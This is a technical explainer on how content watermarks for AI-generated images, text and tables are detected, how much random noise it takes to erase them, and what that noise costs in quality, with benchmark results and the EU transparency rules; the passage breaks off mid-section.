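# How well content watermarks survive added noise, and what removal costs in usefulness

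## What is a content watermark, and how does a detector decide that one is present?

A content watermark is a statistical signal in an image, a text, a recording or a data table. People do not notice the signal, but anyone with the right key can test for it. Media companies used watermarks to fight piracy and measure audiences long before generative AI. Most recent work is meant to let people check whether a picture or a paragraph came from an AI system.

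Watermarks differ from metadata, the descriptive record that a file carries alongside its content. An industry standard called C2PA (after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity) adds a cryptographically signed note about the content's origin to that record. The note is hard to forge, but it is very easily lost. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthID-Image*, their account of Google DeepMind's image watermark, that ordinary software often strips metadata by accident. Taking a screenshot also removes it. A watermark is part of the pixels or words themselves, so it stays with them when they are copied.

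A content watermark is vulnerable because the pixels or words themselves carry its signal, so anything that changes them also changes the signal. Someone who wants to remove the watermark can keep adding random noise until the detector no longer finds it, but the noise also damages the content. Robustness therefore depends on both how much noise it takes to defeat the detector and how useful the content still is at that point.

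### How a mark gets into the content

An embedding procedure takes an original item and a secret key and produces a marked item that should look the same. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, write $x$ for the original image and $x_w$ for the marked one, and call the mark Δ-invisible if the distance between the two is at most Δ. Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all pixel values, and it can be large even for a change that hardly anyone would see. For example, a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels holds 786,432 values between 0 and 255, and shifting each by 1 gives a distance of about 887.

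Image schemes differ mostly in when they add the mark. A *post-hoc watermark* is added to finished content. Older post-hoc schemes slightly change the coefficients of a frequency transform, and newer ones train two neural networks together, an encoder that writes the mark and a decoder that reads it. SynthID-Image is post-hoc, so Google can apply it to the output of any generator. A model-based scheme alters the generator. Stable Signature, for example, retrains only the component that turns an image model's compressed internal representation into pixels, so every image the model produces is already marked. An *initial-noise watermark* is added before generation begins. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The Tree-Ring scheme hides a pattern in that starting noise, and the detector recovers it by running the process backwards. *WAVES*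 (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests image watermarks against 26 different attacks, sorts schemes in roughly this way. Zhao and colleagues class Tree-Ring as a *semantic watermark*, meaning that the mark is carried by the image's content or layout rather than its fine detail.

Text watermarks work through word choice. A language model writes one token (a word or word piece) at a time, and at many steps several tokens would do. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines the choice. With the watermark on, the key and the few preceding words determine it, and someone with the key can later check whether the choices in a passage match the key more often than expected by chance. Where only one continuation is right, as after "2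 + 2 =", the watermark can't affect the choice. Data tables can be watermarked in a similar way, because many cells could hold any of several nearly equal values without harm, and a generator can use the key to make some of those values more likely.

### From a score to a verdict

The detector usually receives only the suspect item and the key, a setup that Gowal and colleagues call *blind* watermarking. It computes a score for how well the item agrees with the key, and labels the item as marked if the score passes a threshold. A blind detector cannot subtract the original image from the suspect one because it does not have the original.

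Many image schemes embed a message, a string of bits, and use it for the score. The extractor pulls a string of the same length out of any image whatsoever. It returns 32 zeros and ones even for a holiday photograph that no watermarking tool ever touched. The detector then counts how many of those bits agree with the secret message. If the image carries no mark, each extracted bit is in effect a coin flip, so about 16 of the 32 should agree by luck. The chance of $t$ or more agreements is

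$$P(M \ge t) = \frac{1}{2^{32}} \sum_{i=t}^{32} \binom{32}{i}.$$

There are $2^{32}$, or about 4.29 billion, possible strings, and 43,081,973 of them (1.003%) match the secret message in at least 23 places. Zhao and colleagues want the chance of a false alarm to be below 1%, so they require at least 23 matching bits before they call an image marked. A threshold of 23 narrowly misses that target, and 24 (0.35%) is the smallest that meets it. The miss matters little, but the scale is coarse enough that requiring one more bit cuts false alarms by almost two thirds.

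The same result is often expressed as a *z-score*, the number of standard deviations by which a count exceeds the average expected by chance. For 32 fair coin flips the standard deviation is about 2.83, so 23 matches, which is 7 above the average of 16, give a z-score of about 2.5. The z-score is useful for text because passages vary in length. If the same proportion of choices, 72%, agreed with the key over 320 tokens where chance would give half, the z-score would be 7.8, which is overwhelming evidence. Short passages therefore give weak evidence, and a better detector can't fully make up for it.

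The coin-flip assumption may not hold, because a neural network's outputs on real photographs need not behave like 32 fair and independent coins. The network may favour a 1 in some positions, or err on several bits together, and then the formula gives the wrong false-alarm rate. It is safer to run the detector on many unmarked items and set the threshold so that the desired share of them triggers it. Gowal and colleagues calibrate every scheme they compare this way, and *WAVES* also avoids depending on any particular statistical test.

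Detecting a mark is a different job from reading its message, and noise ruins the reading much sooner. The usual measure for reading is *bit accuracy*, the share of the message's bits that come out right, where 50% is pure guessing. Suppose that noise leaves every bit with the same chance of coming out right, independently of the others. The binomial formula then gives these figures for a 32-bit mark:

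| Bit accuracy after noise | Detected if 23 bits must match (false alarms 1.0%) | Detected if 26 bits must match (false alarms 0.03%) | All 32 bits read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 96% | 3% |
| 75% | 74% | 28% | 0.01% |
| 60% | 12% | 0.9% | practically never |
| 50% (guessing) | 1.0% | 0.03% | practically never |

When bit accuracy falls from 100% to 90%, the detector still recognises almost every marked image, but it reads the whole message correctly only about one time in thirty. The table shows this difference, which helps explain why Gowal and colleagues treat detection and message-reading as separate problems in SynthID-Image. Designers can make message-reading more reliable by using some of the bits for error correction, though that leaves fewer for the message.

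Tracing an image to a user is harder than detecting a watermark because the message has to single out one user among many. If a detector compares an unmarked image with the messages of 1,000 users and accepts 23 matching bits, it will wrongly match the image to ten users on average. Identification therefore needs a much stricter threshold than detection, so it fails with less noise.

### Why the false positive rate comes first

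A detector's *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of unmarked items that it wrongly flags as marked, and its *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of marked items that it detects. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. In the table, the same images under the same noise (75% bit accuracy) give a TPR of 74% when the detector requires 23 matching bits and 28% when it requires 26. A TPR is therefore close to meaningless unless the FPR is reported with it.

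Overall accuracy is misleading when few images carry a watermark. If a platform checks a million images and 1,000 are marked, calling every image unmarked would be right 99.9% of the time. A detector with a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% would raise about 10,000 false alarms on the same images, ten for every marked one. At an FPR of 0.1%, it would still raise about 1,000, and many people would be wrongly told that their photographs were machine-generated.

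Researchers sometimes report another summary, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random marked item scores higher than a random unmarked one. It averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. Suppose the scores of marked and unmarked items follow two bell curves of equal width, with averages two standard deviations apart. (This gap is the *separation*, written d′.) The AUROC is then 0.92, which looks good, and the best possible accuracy on an even mix of marked and unmarked items is 84%. But at an FPR of 0.1% the detector recognises only 14% of marked items, which is too few for most practical purposes.

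*WAVES* and Gowal and colleagues therefore report the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate. Zhao and colleagues use a detection rule that corresponds to a false positive rate of about 1%. Results from these works cannot be compared without some correction, because the looser rule makes the same watermark seem more robust.

### An attacker with nothing but the marked content

The amount of noise needed to remove a watermark also depends on what the attacker knows. Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who has only watermarked images, does not know the embedding procedure, the key or the detector, and cannot test images on the detector. They also assume that the attacker has unlimited computing power and unlimited outside knowledge, except about the watermark.

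The simplest attack for someone who doesn't know where the mark is is to add an independent random number to every value, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The standard deviation of that number is the *noise level*, σ. On the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image, σ = 8 shifts about two thirds of the values by eight steps or fewer. Because the noise isn't aimed at the mark, much of it doesn't damage the mark. An attacker who knows part of the generator, or who can query the detector repeatedly, can aim the change and make a much smaller one.

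A word can't be changed by 3%, so text has no direct equivalent of σ. The closest thing to random noise is to swap, delete or insert tokens at random, with the share of changed tokens as the noise level. In tables, the method used for images also works for columns of measurements, but it makes little sense for a column of postcodes.

### What the noise costs

*Utility* is how well the altered content still serves its purpose, and every kind of content needs its own measure. For images the oldest is the *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR), a logarithmic score in decibels:

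$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the average squared difference between the two images' pixel values. For plain random noise the MSE is simply σ² (leaving aside values that hit the ends of the scale), so σ = 2.55 gives 40 dB, σ = 8 gives about 30 dB, and σ = 25.5 gives 20 dB. Higher means closer. The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) compares patterns of brightness and contrast within small windows and reaches 1 for identical images. *Learned perceptual image patch similarity* (LPIPS) feeds both images through a neural network and measures how far apart the network's internal responses lie, so for LPIPS lower is better.

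All of these measures can mislead. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel lowers its PSNR sharply, though no viewer would notice. The PSNR barely changes if one digit on a price tag is smudged, even though the picture may now be useless to the shop that needs it. *WAVES* therefore uses eight measures, including automatic scores for beauty and for visible flaws. Gowal and colleagues call the common automatic measures unreliable, though good enough as stand-ins during development. To assess quality, they rely mainly on people who look at images and report artefacts. Human ratings are slow and expensive, which is presumably why most robustness papers do without them.

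Noise added to text should preserve its meaning, so evaluators compare the altered passage with the marked one, using an automatic similarity score or readers' judgements. They also consider grammar, since random word swaps quickly ruin sentences. The test for a data table is more concrete. Analysts train one predictive model on the table before the noise is added and another on the noisy table, then compare their accuracy on real records that they held back. The drop in accuracy measures how much usefulness the table lost in removing the watermark.

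A *trade-off curve* shows how detection and utility change as an attack gets stronger. *WAVES* applies an attack at a range of strengths, measures TPR at 0.1% FPR and image quality at each strength, and plots one against the other. With no noise, detection is near 100% and the image loses no quality. Adding more noise lowers the quality and eventually makes detection fail. Detection of a fragile watermark drops sharply while the image still looks perfect, whereas a sturdy watermark remains detectable until the image is almost useless. The plot can also rank attacks by how much quality each one removes in bringing detection down to a chosen level, such as 10%.

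*WAVES* merges its quality measures into one axis for its curves by rescaling each measure according to the spread of results in its own collection of attacked images, so that the 10th percentile becomes 0.1 and the 90th becomes 0.9. A degradation of 0.5 therefore means middling damage compared with the other attacks in the collection, not that the picture has lost half its quality. A different set of attacks would shift the scale.

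Adding a watermark also degrades the content, even before anyone tries to remove it. Gowal and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between quality, robustness and message length, and note that embedding a long message robustly becomes trivial if the mark is allowed to be visible. A scheme can therefore rank first for robustness simply because its mark is more visible. Comparisons between schemes are fair only when the marks are about equally visible and carry about the same number of bits, and published comparisons do not always meet both conditions.

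### Watermarks in use, and what European law asks of them

By 2025 Google had put SynthID-Image on more than ten billion images and video frames. SynthID also covers text and audio, and Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in spreading it. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its new Claude models would mark their text with a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Light editing probably leaves this mark in place, but a complete rewrite removes it. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists older models too, with the caveat that six of them may not carry the mark reliably when a developer changes certain sampling settings. A positive result shows that Claude was probably involved at some point, but not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it.

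European law is a large part of the reason. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way, with techniques that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Systems already on the market had until 2 December, and large companies that fail to comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The article does not mention watermarks, but the European Commission accepts a voluntary code of practice as a way to show compliance, and that code calls for them. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) asks for an imperceptible watermark in everything except text shorter than 200 tokens. By 18 November the Commission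 counted 103 signatories to the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

The code lists adding and removing noise among the ordinary processing that marks should withstand, along with compression, cropping and paraphrase. Signatories should also assess deliberate removal and regeneration attacks (regeneration means adding noise and then rebuilding a clean image with a denoiser or generative model). The code sets no noise level, required TPR or maximum FPR. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test against their own, and they may count all their marking techniques together, so signed metadata can make up for a weak watermark. The code also asks signatories to offer the public free detectors for content that the public may see. This weakens the assumption that an attacker has no detector, although the code encourages limits on how often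 people can query one. For plain text, companies may restrict access to vetted users, and Anthropic's text detector is so far open only to approved organisations.

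## Why can a small perturbation erase one watermark and leave another intact?

Even if the European code set a noise level, no single level would suit every watermark. Noise far too small to affect any analysis of a data column can erase a watermark carried by 10,000 cells, while a watermark in a photograph can survive noise that covers the picture in grain. Arithmetic explains most of this difference, as we can see by comparing two simple watermarks, one made by adding a faint pattern to a whole picture and the other by shifting a set of numbers slightly into narrow bins.

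### A faint pattern across a whole picture

The embedder draws a secret pattern $u$, with one number for every value in the picture, and scales it so that the squares of those numbers add up to 1. It then adds Δ times the pattern to the original picture $x$ to get the marked picture $x_w = x + \Delta u$. Since $u$ has length 1, the marked picture is exactly Δ away from the original, so Δ is the watermark size.

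To test a suspect picture, the detector multiplies each value by the matching number in the pattern and adds up the products. Engineers call this sum a correlation and write it $\langle y, u\rangle$. If someone has added random noise $z$ to the marked picture, the sum splits into three parts:

$$\langle x_w + z,\, u\rangle = \langle x, u\rangle + \Delta + \langle z, u\rangle .$$

The part $\langle x, u\rangle$ is whatever the picture itself happens to contribute. A blind detector can't subtract it. Over many pictures it averages roughly zero, with a standard deviation that we can call $s$. The part $\langle z, u\rangle$ comes from the noise. Each noise value has standard deviation σ, and a weighted sum of independent values whose squared weights total 1 again has standard deviation σ, however many values the picture contains. An unmarked picture gives the same sum without the Δ. The separation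 between marked and unmarked pictures is therefore

$$d' = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2}} .$$

A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, each on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). A mark that leaves the PSNR at 40 dB changes a typical value by 0.01, so Δ is 0.01 × √196,608, or about 4.43. If $s$ is 0.05, the separation before any noise is about 89. Adding noise with σ = 0.1 lowers the PSNR to 20 dB and makes the picture visibly grainy, but the separation only falls to about 40. A false positive rate of 0.1% requires a score 3.09 standard deviations above the unmarked average, so the detector still recognises practically every marked picture.

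The mark can't be detected from any single value, because the noise there is ten times as large. But every value's share of the mark shifts the sum in the same direction, while the noise raises it in some places and lowers it in others, and so mostly cancels. Geometrically, the noise has a length of about 44, ten times that of the mark, but it points in a random direction in a space of 196,608 dimensions. Only its component along $u$ affects the score, and that component is typically about 0.1.

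The noise would need a standard deviation of about 1.43 to bring the separation down to 3.09, where the detector misses half of the marked pictures. This estimate ignores values that hit the ends of the scale. A standard deviation of 1.43 is more than the whole range from black to white, so the pictures would be unrecognisable.

A message fails before detection does, for the reason given in the last section. Suppose the embedder splits the picture among 32 bits, giving each bit its own pattern over 6,144 values. The sign of the pattern encodes a 0 or a 1. At σ = 0.5, each bit is read correctly about 94% of the time, but all 32 are correct only about one time in seven, even though the separation for the whole picture is still almost 9.

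The value of 0.05 for $s$ favors the detector. With a pattern that looks like plain static, $s$ is about as large as the picture's own contrast, which for an ordinary photograph might be 0.25 on this scale. The separation is then about 18 before the noise and 16 after it. The noise makes little difference because the picture already interferes more than the noise does. Reducing $s$ to 0.05 requires filtering out most of the picture before correlating, or choosing a pattern that avoids the large smooth shapes that contain most of a photograph's energy.

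### The same change in fewer places

If the embedder changes only 500 of the 196,608 values, each still by 0.01, the watermark size drops to 0.01 × √500, or 0.22. With $s$ at 0.05, the separation is 4.5 before any noise is added, so the detector recognises 92% of marked pictures at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Noise of σ = 0.1, which barely affected the larger mark, lowers the separation to 2.0, and the detector recognises only 14%. Noise of σ = 0.052, about half as strong, makes the detector miss half the marked pictures, at a PSNR of nearly 26 dB.

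These percentages assume that the operator resets the threshold for noisy pictures. An operator who keeps the threshold set for clean pictures will recognise 73% of the noisy marked pictures, but will also flag about 8% of the noisy unmarked ones. Noise widens the spread of scores in both groups, so part of its effect at a fixed threshold is to cause false alarms.

The mark in those 500 values is weaker because each value can change only slightly before the change becomes visible. If the embedder packed the full watermark size of 4.43 into them, the formula would again give a separation of 40, but each value would have to change by 0.2, a fifth of the whole scale, and the picture would have visible specks. With the change per value limited, the watermark size can grow only with the square root of the number of values changed. For this kind of mark, changing a hundred times as many values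 therefore lets it survive about ten times as much noise.

### A mark in the third decimal place

A watermark can also be hidden in a table of numbers. Suppose a column contains measurements with a standard deviation of 1, written to many decimal places. The embedder divides the number line into bins of width $q$ = 0.001 and labels every other bin green. It moves each value outside the green bins to a random point in the nearest green bin, so no value moves by more than 0.0015.

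In an unmarked column about half the values lie in green bins by chance. If $T$ of the $n$ values are green, the z-score is

$$z = 2\sqrt{n}\left(\frac{T}{n} - \frac{1}{2}\right) = \sqrt{n}\,E ,$$

where $E$ is the green excess, the share of values inside green bins minus the share outside. He, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Generative Tabular Data*, use this score for single columns. In a fully marked column $E$ is 1, so 10,000 cells give a z-score of 100.

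To see what noise does, score each position on the number line +1 if it is green and −1 if it isn't. The result is a square wave that repeats every $2q$. A square wave is a sum of sine waves, the longest with period $2q$ and the others with periods a third, a fifth, a seventh of that, and so on. Adding Gaussian noise to a position blurs each sine wave, and multiplies the average height of one with period $P$ by $\exp(-2\pi^2\sigma^2/P^2)$. Averaging the blurred waves over values that start anywhere within a green bin gives

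$$E(\sigma) = \frac{8}{\pi^2}\sum_{k=1,3,5,\dots} \frac{1}{k^2}\, e^{-k^2\pi^2\sigma^2/2q^2} \;\approx\; 0.81\, e^{-\pi^2\sigma^2/2q^2} .$$

The approximation keeps only the longest wave, because the others vanish much sooner. It is already good once σ is half a bin.

| Noise level σ | Green excess | z-score of 10,000 cells | Cells needed for a z-score of 3.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 100 | 10 |
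| a quarter of a bin | 0.60 | 60 | 27 |
| half a bin | 0.24 | 24 | about 170 |
| one bin | 0.0058 | 0.6 | about 281,000 |
| one and a half bins | 0.000012 | 0.001 | about 64 billion |
| two bins | 0.000000002 | practically 0 | about 2 billion billion |

Adding noise with a standard deviation of one bin width (σ = 0.001) lowers the z-score from 100 to about 0.6, which is no evidence of a watermark. The same noise raises the column's variance from 1 to 1.000001. Averages, correlations and fitted models would not change enough to matter to an analyst.

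The last column of the table shows how this mark differs from the pattern in the picture. A designer can offset twice the noise on the pattern with four times as many carriers, but for the bins, going from one bin width of noise to two multiplies the number of cells required by several trillion. Once the noise is wider than a bin, a value's final position gives almost no clue to the bin it started in, so collecting more values helps a detector very little.

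The oldest way of hiding data in pictures has the same weakness. It overwrites the lowest binary digit of each value, so even numbers stand for 0 and odd numbers for 1. On the 0–255 scale, the bins are one step wide. If all 196,608 values of the example picture carry a known sequence of digits, the z-score is 443 before any noise is added. Noise of one and a half steps, rounded back to whole numbers, lowers it to about 0.01 while the PSNR stays above 44 dB. That noise is less visible than the pattern mark itself, and both marks use every value in the picture.

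Strictly alternating bins are an idealisation. He et al. group neighbouring bins in pairs and pick one of each pair at random to be green, so the pattern varies more slowly in places and noise erases it more gradually than in the table. A rough calculation for 10,000 cells puts the z-score at 10 to 13 when the noise equals one bin width and at 1 to 2 when it equals two, which is still tiny compared with the data. They also prove that as the bins become narrower, the chance that noise with any continuous distribution moves a green value out of the green bins approaches one half. Noise must also reach nearly every cell to erase the watermark. If an attacker leaves 5% of 10,000 cells unchanged, those cells alone keep the z-score at about 5.

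An owner who has kept the original table can detect the watermark much more reliably. For the column above, the marked and original versions differ by a distance of about 0.058. Noise of 0.001 has a component of only about 0.001 along that difference, so the distance between the two versions is about 58 times the noise, and the owner can easily tell a noisy copy of one from a noisy copy of the other. The blind detector can't use the information that remains in the column because it doesn't know the original values.

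### What to compare the noise with

The noise in the picture was ten times the mark's change to each value, and perhaps 40% of the picture's own contrast, yet the mark survived. The noise in the column was only a thousandth of the data's spread, but it erased the mark. The ratio of noise to content is therefore a poor guide to robustness, though it indicates how much the attack reduces usefulness. Whether the mark survives depends on how the noise compares with the mark's carriers, the quantities that the detector reads.

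An added pattern is in effect carried by one number, the correlation, which the mark shifts by Δ and the noise shifts by about σ. The number of values matters because it determines how large Δ can be before someone notices. A mark in bins is carried by each value separately, so noise of a few bin widths erases it, whatever the size of the table.

"Fine detail" can mean two things here. The bins are fine because the mark depends on tiny differences in a number. A pattern is fine if it varies quickly from pixel to pixel, as the texture of grass does. Independent Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, so it affects a rapidly varying pattern no more than a slowly varying one with the same Δ. The rapid pattern may even be easier to detect, because photographs have little energy at high frequencies and $s$ is smaller. Blurring, compression, and a denoiser run after the noise do remove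 rapid patterns. If noise alone erases such a pattern while the picture still looks good, the watermark is probably small or the detector uses little of it.

### From radio to a game against the attacker

Spreading a weak signal over a wide band is an old radio technique for limiting the harm from interference at any one frequency. Cox, Kilian and colleagues (1996), in *A secure, robust watermark for multimedia*, applied it to pictures, sound and video. They argued that the mark should sit in the components that people notice most, because damaging those also damages the content. Spreading the mark thinly keeps it from showing. In their tests it survived conversion to an analogue signal and back, resampling, dithering and recompression. Their detector compared the content with the original, so $s$ drops out of the formula and the separation is Δ/σ.

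Blind detectors don't have the original content. Chen and Wornell (2001), in *Quantization Index Modulation*, showed how much a blind detector loses when the content itself acts as noise. This loss is avoidable because the embedder has the original and can take it into account. Their method rounds the content to one of two interleaved grids, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. If each grid has points a distance $h$ apart, the nearest point of the other grid is $h/2$ away. The detector finds the closest point on either grid and reports which grid it belongs to. The marked content sits exactly on a grid point, so neither variation in the original content nor a shift of less than $h/4$ can cause an error. For grids in any number of dimensions, the bit survives every perturbation shorter than half the minimum distance between the two grids.

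How well a watermark survives noise depends heavily on what the embedder rounds. Rounding a number to a grid of spacing $h$ gives an average squared error of $h^2/12$. Suppose the embedder hides one bit in the example picture, again at 40 dB. If it rounds each of the 196,608 values separately, the spacing can be about 0.035. Noise of 0.1 then moves a typical value by nearly three steps, and by the same calculation as for the green bins, less than $10^{-71}$ of the signal's original strength remains. If the embedder instead rounds a single number, the picture's correlation with a secret pattern, the same watermark size allows a spacing of about 15.4. The noise still moves that number by only about 0.1, and it would take a shift of 3.8 to cause an error.

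The two versions have equal watermark sizes, and both are guaranteed safe against any perturbation shorter than 3.8. The noise has a length of 44, so the guarantee doesn't apply to either. Chen and Wornell explain the difference with a picture of two values, in which rounding each separately creates more directions in which a perturbation can reach a wrong grid point. With 196,608 values, there are wrong points on every side. In the version that rounds one correlation, which they call spread-transform dither modulation, only movement along the pattern can cause an error, and random noise causes very little movement in that direction. When the content is 30 dB stronger than the noise, they calculate that this method improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 28.8 dB over simply adding the pattern, a factor of about 750.

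Grids are sensitive to brightness changes, even without noise. Brightening the picture by 2% moves a value of 0.8 by 0.016, which on a grid of spacing 0.035 is almost the distance to the opposite bit. *Improved Spread Spectrum* (2003) avoids this sensitivity. It keeps the added pattern but has the embedder compensate for the content's own contribution, which gains about as much against noise as grids do. In the example with $s$ = 0.25, full compensation uses very little of the watermark size of 4.43, and the margin for reading one bit at σ = 0.1 rises from about 16 standard deviations to 44. This helps in reading a message, but the scores of unmarked pictures vary as much as before because no embedder has adjusted them, and the threshold against false alarms has to allow for that variation.

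Chen and Wornell also give the limit that no scheme can beat when the attack is Gaussian noise. If embedding changes each value by $D_1$ on average (as a squared error) and the noise has variance $D_2$, the most that a reader can recover is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{D_1}{D_2}\right) \text{ bits per value.}$$

The formula applies to content that looks like Gaussian static, and it doesn't include the content's variance. For the example picture, with $D_1$ = 0.0001 and $D_2$ = 0.01, the limit is about 1,400 bits, even though the noise has made the picture plainly grainy. If the watermark reader had to treat content with a standard deviation of 0.25 as further noise, the limit would fall to about 195 bits.

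The refined version of their method that reaches this limit spaces the grid points further apart and then undoes part of the rounding, so the visible change stays the same. The best spacing gets wider as the mark gets weaker relative to the expected noise. In the example, it is about a hundred times wider than for plain rounding of each value. Error-correcting codes then have to combine the faint evidence from many values. So even a grid on individual values can withstand heavy noise if its designer planned for that noise and made the steps coarse enough.

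The analysis so far leaves out attackers who adapt. Moulin and O'Sullivan (2003), in *Information-theoretic analysis of information hiding*, treat watermarking as a game in which each side may distort the content only up to a set limit. The value of the game is the hiding capacity, the most information that can get through. They found that many existing systems operated far below this capacity. The attacker's best strategy solves the same kind of problem as ideal lossy compression, which finds the shortest description of the content at a given level of distortion.

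Cohen and Lapidoth (2002), in *The Gaussian Watermarking Game*, solve the game for Gaussian content and show how much weaker an attacker is when limited to adding noise. If the attacker can only add noise that doesn't depend on the marked content, the capacity is again $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+D_1/D_2)$, and Gaussian noise does the most damage. An attacker without this restriction does better by fading the content towards its average and adding slightly less noise. In the example, cutting the contrast by 16% and adding noise of 0.092 uses the same 20 dB allowance as adding noise of 0.1, but lowers the limit from about 1,400 bits to about 1,190.

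That gain is modest, but it grows with the size of the attack. At 12 dB, noise alone still leaves room for more than 220 bits. If slightly more distortion is allowed, the free attacker can replace the picture with flat grey, which leaves no readable bits. In this game, the capacity reaches zero only when the allowed distortion exceeds the content's power, which in effect means the attacker is allowed to destroy the content.

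Real content is easier to attack than Gaussian static. Cohen and Lapidoth prove that, of all content with a given power in a broad class, independent Gaussian values can carry the most watermark bits. Content in which every value is either $+a$ or $-a$ can carry far fewer. The attacker rounds each marked value to the nearer of the two, which removes every small change and restores the content. A mark survives only if the embedder flips whole values, and the distortion limit allows few flips. If that limit is 1% of the content's power for both embedder and attacker, Gaussian content can carry almost half a bit per value and two-valued content at most 0.08. An attacker who knows what clean content looks like can therefore damage a mark more than the amount of distortion suggests.

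Capacity also depends on whether the distortion limit applies to each item or only to the average. All these capacities assume it applies to each item. Cohen and Lapidoth show that if it applies only to the average, the capacity is zero at any level of distortion. The attacker can ruin a small share of the items and leave the rest alone, so the chance of a reading error never goes to zero. Similarly, a published average for image quality can look acceptable even if an attack removes marks by ruining some of the pictures.

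### What the formulas take for granted

The correlation formula assumes that the detector has the pattern and the attacker doesn't. An attacker who knew the pattern could subtract it with a change of length 4.43, compared with 44 for the noise in the example. Attackers who aim perturbations at the detector use partial knowledge of the same kind.

It also assumes that the pattern still lines up with the picture. If the detector's pattern makes an angle θ with the one actually present, the separation becomes

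$$d' = \frac{\Delta\cos\theta}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}} .$$

Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel brings cos θ close to zero if the pattern varies independently from pixel to pixel. The separation of 89 then disappears without any noise or visible change. Practical detectors search over shifts and sizes, or use patterns that tolerate them, but each extra position searched adds another chance of a false alarm. Figures for noise alone are therefore weak evidence of how well a watermark survives cropping or rotation.

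Schemes with a trained encoder and decoder also depart from the formula because they have no fixed pattern. Their designers distort the marked images during training, often with added noise, so that the two networks learn to tolerate distortion. *WaterVIB* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured what one such scheme, EditGuard, adds to pictures. About 76% of the mark's energy lies in the middle and high frequencies, compared with about 13% of the energy in natural images. The mark also has a correlation of 0.45 with the picture that carries it, while random noise has almost none. The encoder evidently adapts the mark to each image, and the decoder has to recognise it without knowing exactly what was added.

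A trained decoder may use only part of the evidence that an ideal detector would, and it may behave unpredictably at noise levels that weren't in its training data. The angle θ between the decoder's response and the mark gives a rough idea of how much separation is lost. If cos θ = 0.05, the separation in the noisy example picture falls from 40 to 2, the same as for the mark that used only 500 values.

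## How well do image watermarks survive plain noise?

An ideal detector can find a watermark spread across an image even when the image is visibly grainy. Most real detectors use a trained network or run a diffusion model backwards, and they may fail to use much of the evidence. Measuring how much they miss requires testing them on watermarked images.

### Noise in five steps

In 2024 *WAVES* compared Tree-Ring, Stable Signature and StegaStamp, a post-hoc scheme trained to survive being photographed off a screen. It drew 5,000 reference images from each of three collections and added Gaussian noise to marked images at five evenly spaced levels, with σ from 0.02 to 0.1 on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. These levels correspond to PSNRs from 34 dB, where the noise is faint, down to 20 dB, where it is obvious. The study stopped there to keep the attacked images at a reasonable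 quality.

Averaged over the five noise levels, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detectors recognised 100% of the images watermarked with StegaStamp, 98.0% of those with Tree-Ring and 87.0% of those with Stable Signature.

Stable Signature's detection rate averages 87.0% over five noise strengths. Its rate at the strongest, σ = 0.1, lies between 35% and 70%, assuming that detection only gets worse as noise increases. The five rates fall short of 100% by a total of 65 percentage points, so the rate at σ = 0.1 is at least 35% even if the whole shortfall came there. It is below 70% because the curve drops below that level within the tested range. The same reasoning puts Tree-Ring between 90% and 95%.

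The team chose these three schemes because earlier studies had found them far more robust than the alternatives. It left out older frequency-transform marks, which were already known to fail under ordinary distortions.

### The same noise on five schemes

Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2026), in *SERUM*, tested more schemes at the strongest of those levels, σ = 0.1. They also tried salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. For each kind of damage they used 5,000 marked and 5,000 unmarked images of 512 by 512 pixels. These are the true positive rates at an FPR of 1%, for images from Stable Diffusion 2.1:

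| Scheme | How the mark gets in and out | No noise | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | Salt-and-pepper noise, 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustMark | Added to the finished image, read by a trained decoder | 100% | 87.0% | 14.8% |
| Stable Signature | Added by the generator's retrained decoder, read by a trained extractor | 100% | 49.0% | 91.0% |
| RingID | Placed in the starting noise, read by running the model backwards | 100% | 92.3% | 100% |
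| GaussMarker | Placed in the starting noise, read by running the model backwards | 100% | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| SERUM | Placed in the starting noise, read by a trained detector | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |

TrustMark and Stable Signature swap ranks between the last two columns, although the two kinds of noise are about equally large. Turning 5% of the pixels in a mid-grey picture black or white gives a PSNR of 19 dB, against 20 dB for the Gaussian noise. An ideal correlation detector would perform almost equally well on both, but trained decoders are sensitive to the kind of noise, so a good result for one kind is weak evidence about another.

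SERUM itself shows how much the detector's training matters. Its embedder mixes a fixed secret pattern $A$ into the fresh starting noise $\eta$:

$$\eta' = \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\eta + \sqrt{\alpha}\,A .$$

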